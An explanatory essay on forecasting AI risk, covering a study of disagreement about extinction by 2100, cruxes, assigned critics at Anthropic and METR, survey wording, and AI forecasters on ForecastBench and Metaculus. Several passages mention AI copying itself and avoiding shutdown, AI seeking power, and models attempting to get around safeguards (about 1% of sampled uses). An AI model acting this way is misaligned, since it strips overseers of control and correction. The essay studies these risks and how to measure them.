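Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, but people who disagree about them can find out what they disagree about. In spring 2023 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for an eight-week project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Half were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts), and half were experts worried about AI. They read background material, argued online and in video calls, and forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an irrecoverable collapse by 2100.

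The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Debate contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Lack of effort doesn't explain the remaining disagreement well, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Both groups could also summarise the other side's arguments well.

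The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's views about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative one with a worried person who starts at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of an answer that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and any other answer would raise it to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. This is an average over the possible answers, and a surprising answer could change minds more.

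Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes, so another saturated benchmark would do little to settle this disagreement. The worried group mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go. The sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or real demonstrations of AI seeking power, and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

The two groups also started from different reference classes. Sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both are fair readings of history, and the method includes no rule for choosing between them. Yet both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at around 90%. Much of their disagreement was about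 how soon things would go wrong, since they gave similar probabilities (30% for sceptics, 40% for the worried) to a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years.

A project with 22 people, recruited because they disagreed, is useful for identifying which evidence each side should look for, but it can't show who is right. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers is sensible if they have learned something new, but circular if everyone is waiting for everyone else.

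### Premortems and assigned critics

In a premortem, a group imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. In assigned dissent, someone is given the job of arguing against the group. Both are popular remedies for groupthink, but there is little evidence that they make forecasts more accurate.

The Good Judgment Project's scenario course, which taught people to challenge their assumptions and consider best and worst cases, is the tested method most similar to a premortem. It improved accuracy, but by less than the probability course did. Within teams, its benefit had disappeared by the last week of a question, when scenario-trained members scored 0.24, untrained members 0.22 and those with probability training 0.19 (lower is better).

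Imagining a failure in detail, as a team does in a premortem, can reveal a danger that nobody had considered, but it doesn't show how likely that failure is. A vivid story may even seem more probable than it should. A team would do better to hold the premortem first and then estimate each failure's probability separately, starting from how often similar failures have happened in comparable cases, where there are any.

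Anthropic has tried assigned dissent. When it published a report in 2025 on the risk of its models acting against people's interests, it included two reviews, one internal and one by METR. METR (2025) notes that Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote the internal review and that METR saw an unredacted draft of that review. Sharing the draft lets an outsider check whether the published version kept the internal critics' objections.

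A colleague who has been assigned to object is easier to ignore than one who believes the objection, and she still works for the company. Outside critics have more freedom. METR's later review of the staff survey found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Such corrections are the best evidence so far for assigned criticism, but there seems to be no study of whether companies that use it estimate risk more accurately.

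### Rewriting a bad survey question

That survey also shows how much depends on wording. It asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, under a heading about abilities that the company didn't expect to see, and its lowest answer covered everything below 50%. METR recommends neutral wording, an option for probabilities below 1% or a free choice of percentage, and more respondents. It also wants companies to report what access respondents had to the model, and for how long. A version that follows this advice might read:

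> Three months from now, your team has an entry-level research post to fill. It could hire a typical new researcher or give the whole job to this model, with the tools you expect to have by then. What is the probability that the model would do the job at least as well, with no more supervision? Your answer can be any number from 0% to 100%, including fractions. How many hours have you used the model, and for what kinds of work? Over the next three months, we will give the model ten week-long tasks from your team's backlog. How many of the results do you expect your team to accept?

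The first question shows whether an employee's "no" means 40% or 1%. The second lets readers give less weight to employees who have barely tried the model. The third, which is an addition to METR's advice, has each employee make a forecast that the company can score within months, so it knows whose judgement to trust next time. If the company follows up on unclear answers, it should contact everyone or a random selection, not only those who gave worrying answers.

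Surveying more people would also help. If none of 60 randomly chosen people answered "yes", the true share who would say "yes" could still plausibly be as high as about 5%, compared with 17% if only 16 people were asked. But a larger sample would not correct a misconception that the respondents share.

METR wants companies that ask how much AI helps to ask about the value of people's work instead of its speed. But value is hard to estimate. METR asked the 349 technical workers it surveyed about value in three ways. Two of the questions should have given matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably. For example, someone who would have needed two months without AI to produce last month's value should also say that, without AI, she would have produced half as much in one month.

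METR also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who might give less biased answers than the workers. That is plausible, since managers compare many employees and help decide what to spend on AI, but METR hasn't tested it. Managers who have just bought an expensive tool may also be biased in its favor. METR would also like to survey the same workers again. In spring 2026, the median respondent expected AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, and METR could compare that with what they report then. Both figures would be self-reports, so a match would show that respondents were consistent but not that their estimates were accurate.

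### AI forecasters

An AI forecaster can answer hundreds of questions overnight and be scored on all of them. It is now disputed whether AI forecasts as well as the best people. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks it collects 500 questions about future events, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Half are generated from public data series and half come from prediction markets and similar sites.

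In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for a test of whether the best system, built by Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate. A high p-value means the test found no clear difference, which can happen because two forecasters are equally good or because the data are too noisy to tell them apart. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

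Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised three objections in *Not So Fast*. The human scores came from a single round in July 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on later questions. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they are known for teamwork and updating. Finally, AI systems may copy the market prices they see. The institute had found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

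Dominus (2026) followed up the last point in *The Copier Line*. On ForecastBench's scale, always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In August 2026 the results on market questions were:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
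| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so their result is not evidence that they forecast better than Cassi's system. Their score rests on only 57 market questions, which is too few to show which forecasts better.

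A live contest avoids most of these problems. In the first months of 2026, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters and ten of the best bots answer the same 99 questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The score for a yes-or-no question that turned out "yes" was

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

The bots averaged −1.25, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the score was −17.7, or about 16% less. Together with the AI victory in September's Metaculus Cup, these results make rough parity on short-term questions believable, even if ForecastBench alone can't prove it.

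Judging AI risk takes more than short-term questions. A company wants to know what will happen if it releases a model, and Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year ago, AI forecasters did significantly worse on such conditional questions. They have also underestimated AI progress, as people have. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because it then raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what fast progress would imply. A company could still use an AI forecaster as a cheap second opinion on short-term questions, provided it checks the forecaster's accuracy against that of extending a simple trend.

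### Harms that give little feedback

All these scores come from short-term questions. Events in the IARPA tournament typically resolved within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, and the questions that Mellers and colleagues scored stayed open for 102 days on average. Skill lets people forecast further ahead, but by months rather than decades. Hindustan Times cites a finding that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on near-term questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk.

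Judgements about rare events are hard to calibrate even over short periods. The shuttle's 24 safe flights did little to show whether the risk of an accident was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Even an accident may not help much, depending on how forecasts are scored. If one assessor puts the chance of a serious accident next year at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and the accident happens, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998 (lower is better). These are almost the same, even though the estimates differ tenfold. A logarithmic score, −ln(p), suits rare harms better because it gives 4.6 and 6.9, but it still wouldn't clearly separate the two assessors if no accident happened.

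Some methods help even when the final answer is unknown. A full probability scale at least shows whether an assessor means 0.1% or 30%. Outside critics can find a miscounted answer or a missing step in an argument. Cruxes replace a question about 2100 with one that someone can answer by 2030. Markets and AI forecasters help much less here, because their advantage comes from constant correction.

The most useful forecasts may be about warning signs, which are more common than disasters. Before each shuttle flight, NASA's engineers could have written down how badly they expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. The design assumed no damage, so a forecast based on it would have failed repeatedly before Challenger was lost. AI companies could do the same with attempts to get around a safeguard. Anthropic found nine in 886 everyday uses of Claude Mythos 5, about 1%. Its staff could predict the next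 model's rate before measuring it. If they kept guessing wrong, they would know that they don't understand their models well enough to call them safe. They would still need a separate estimate of how often such an attempt would end in catastrophe, because counting harmless attempts can't provide one.
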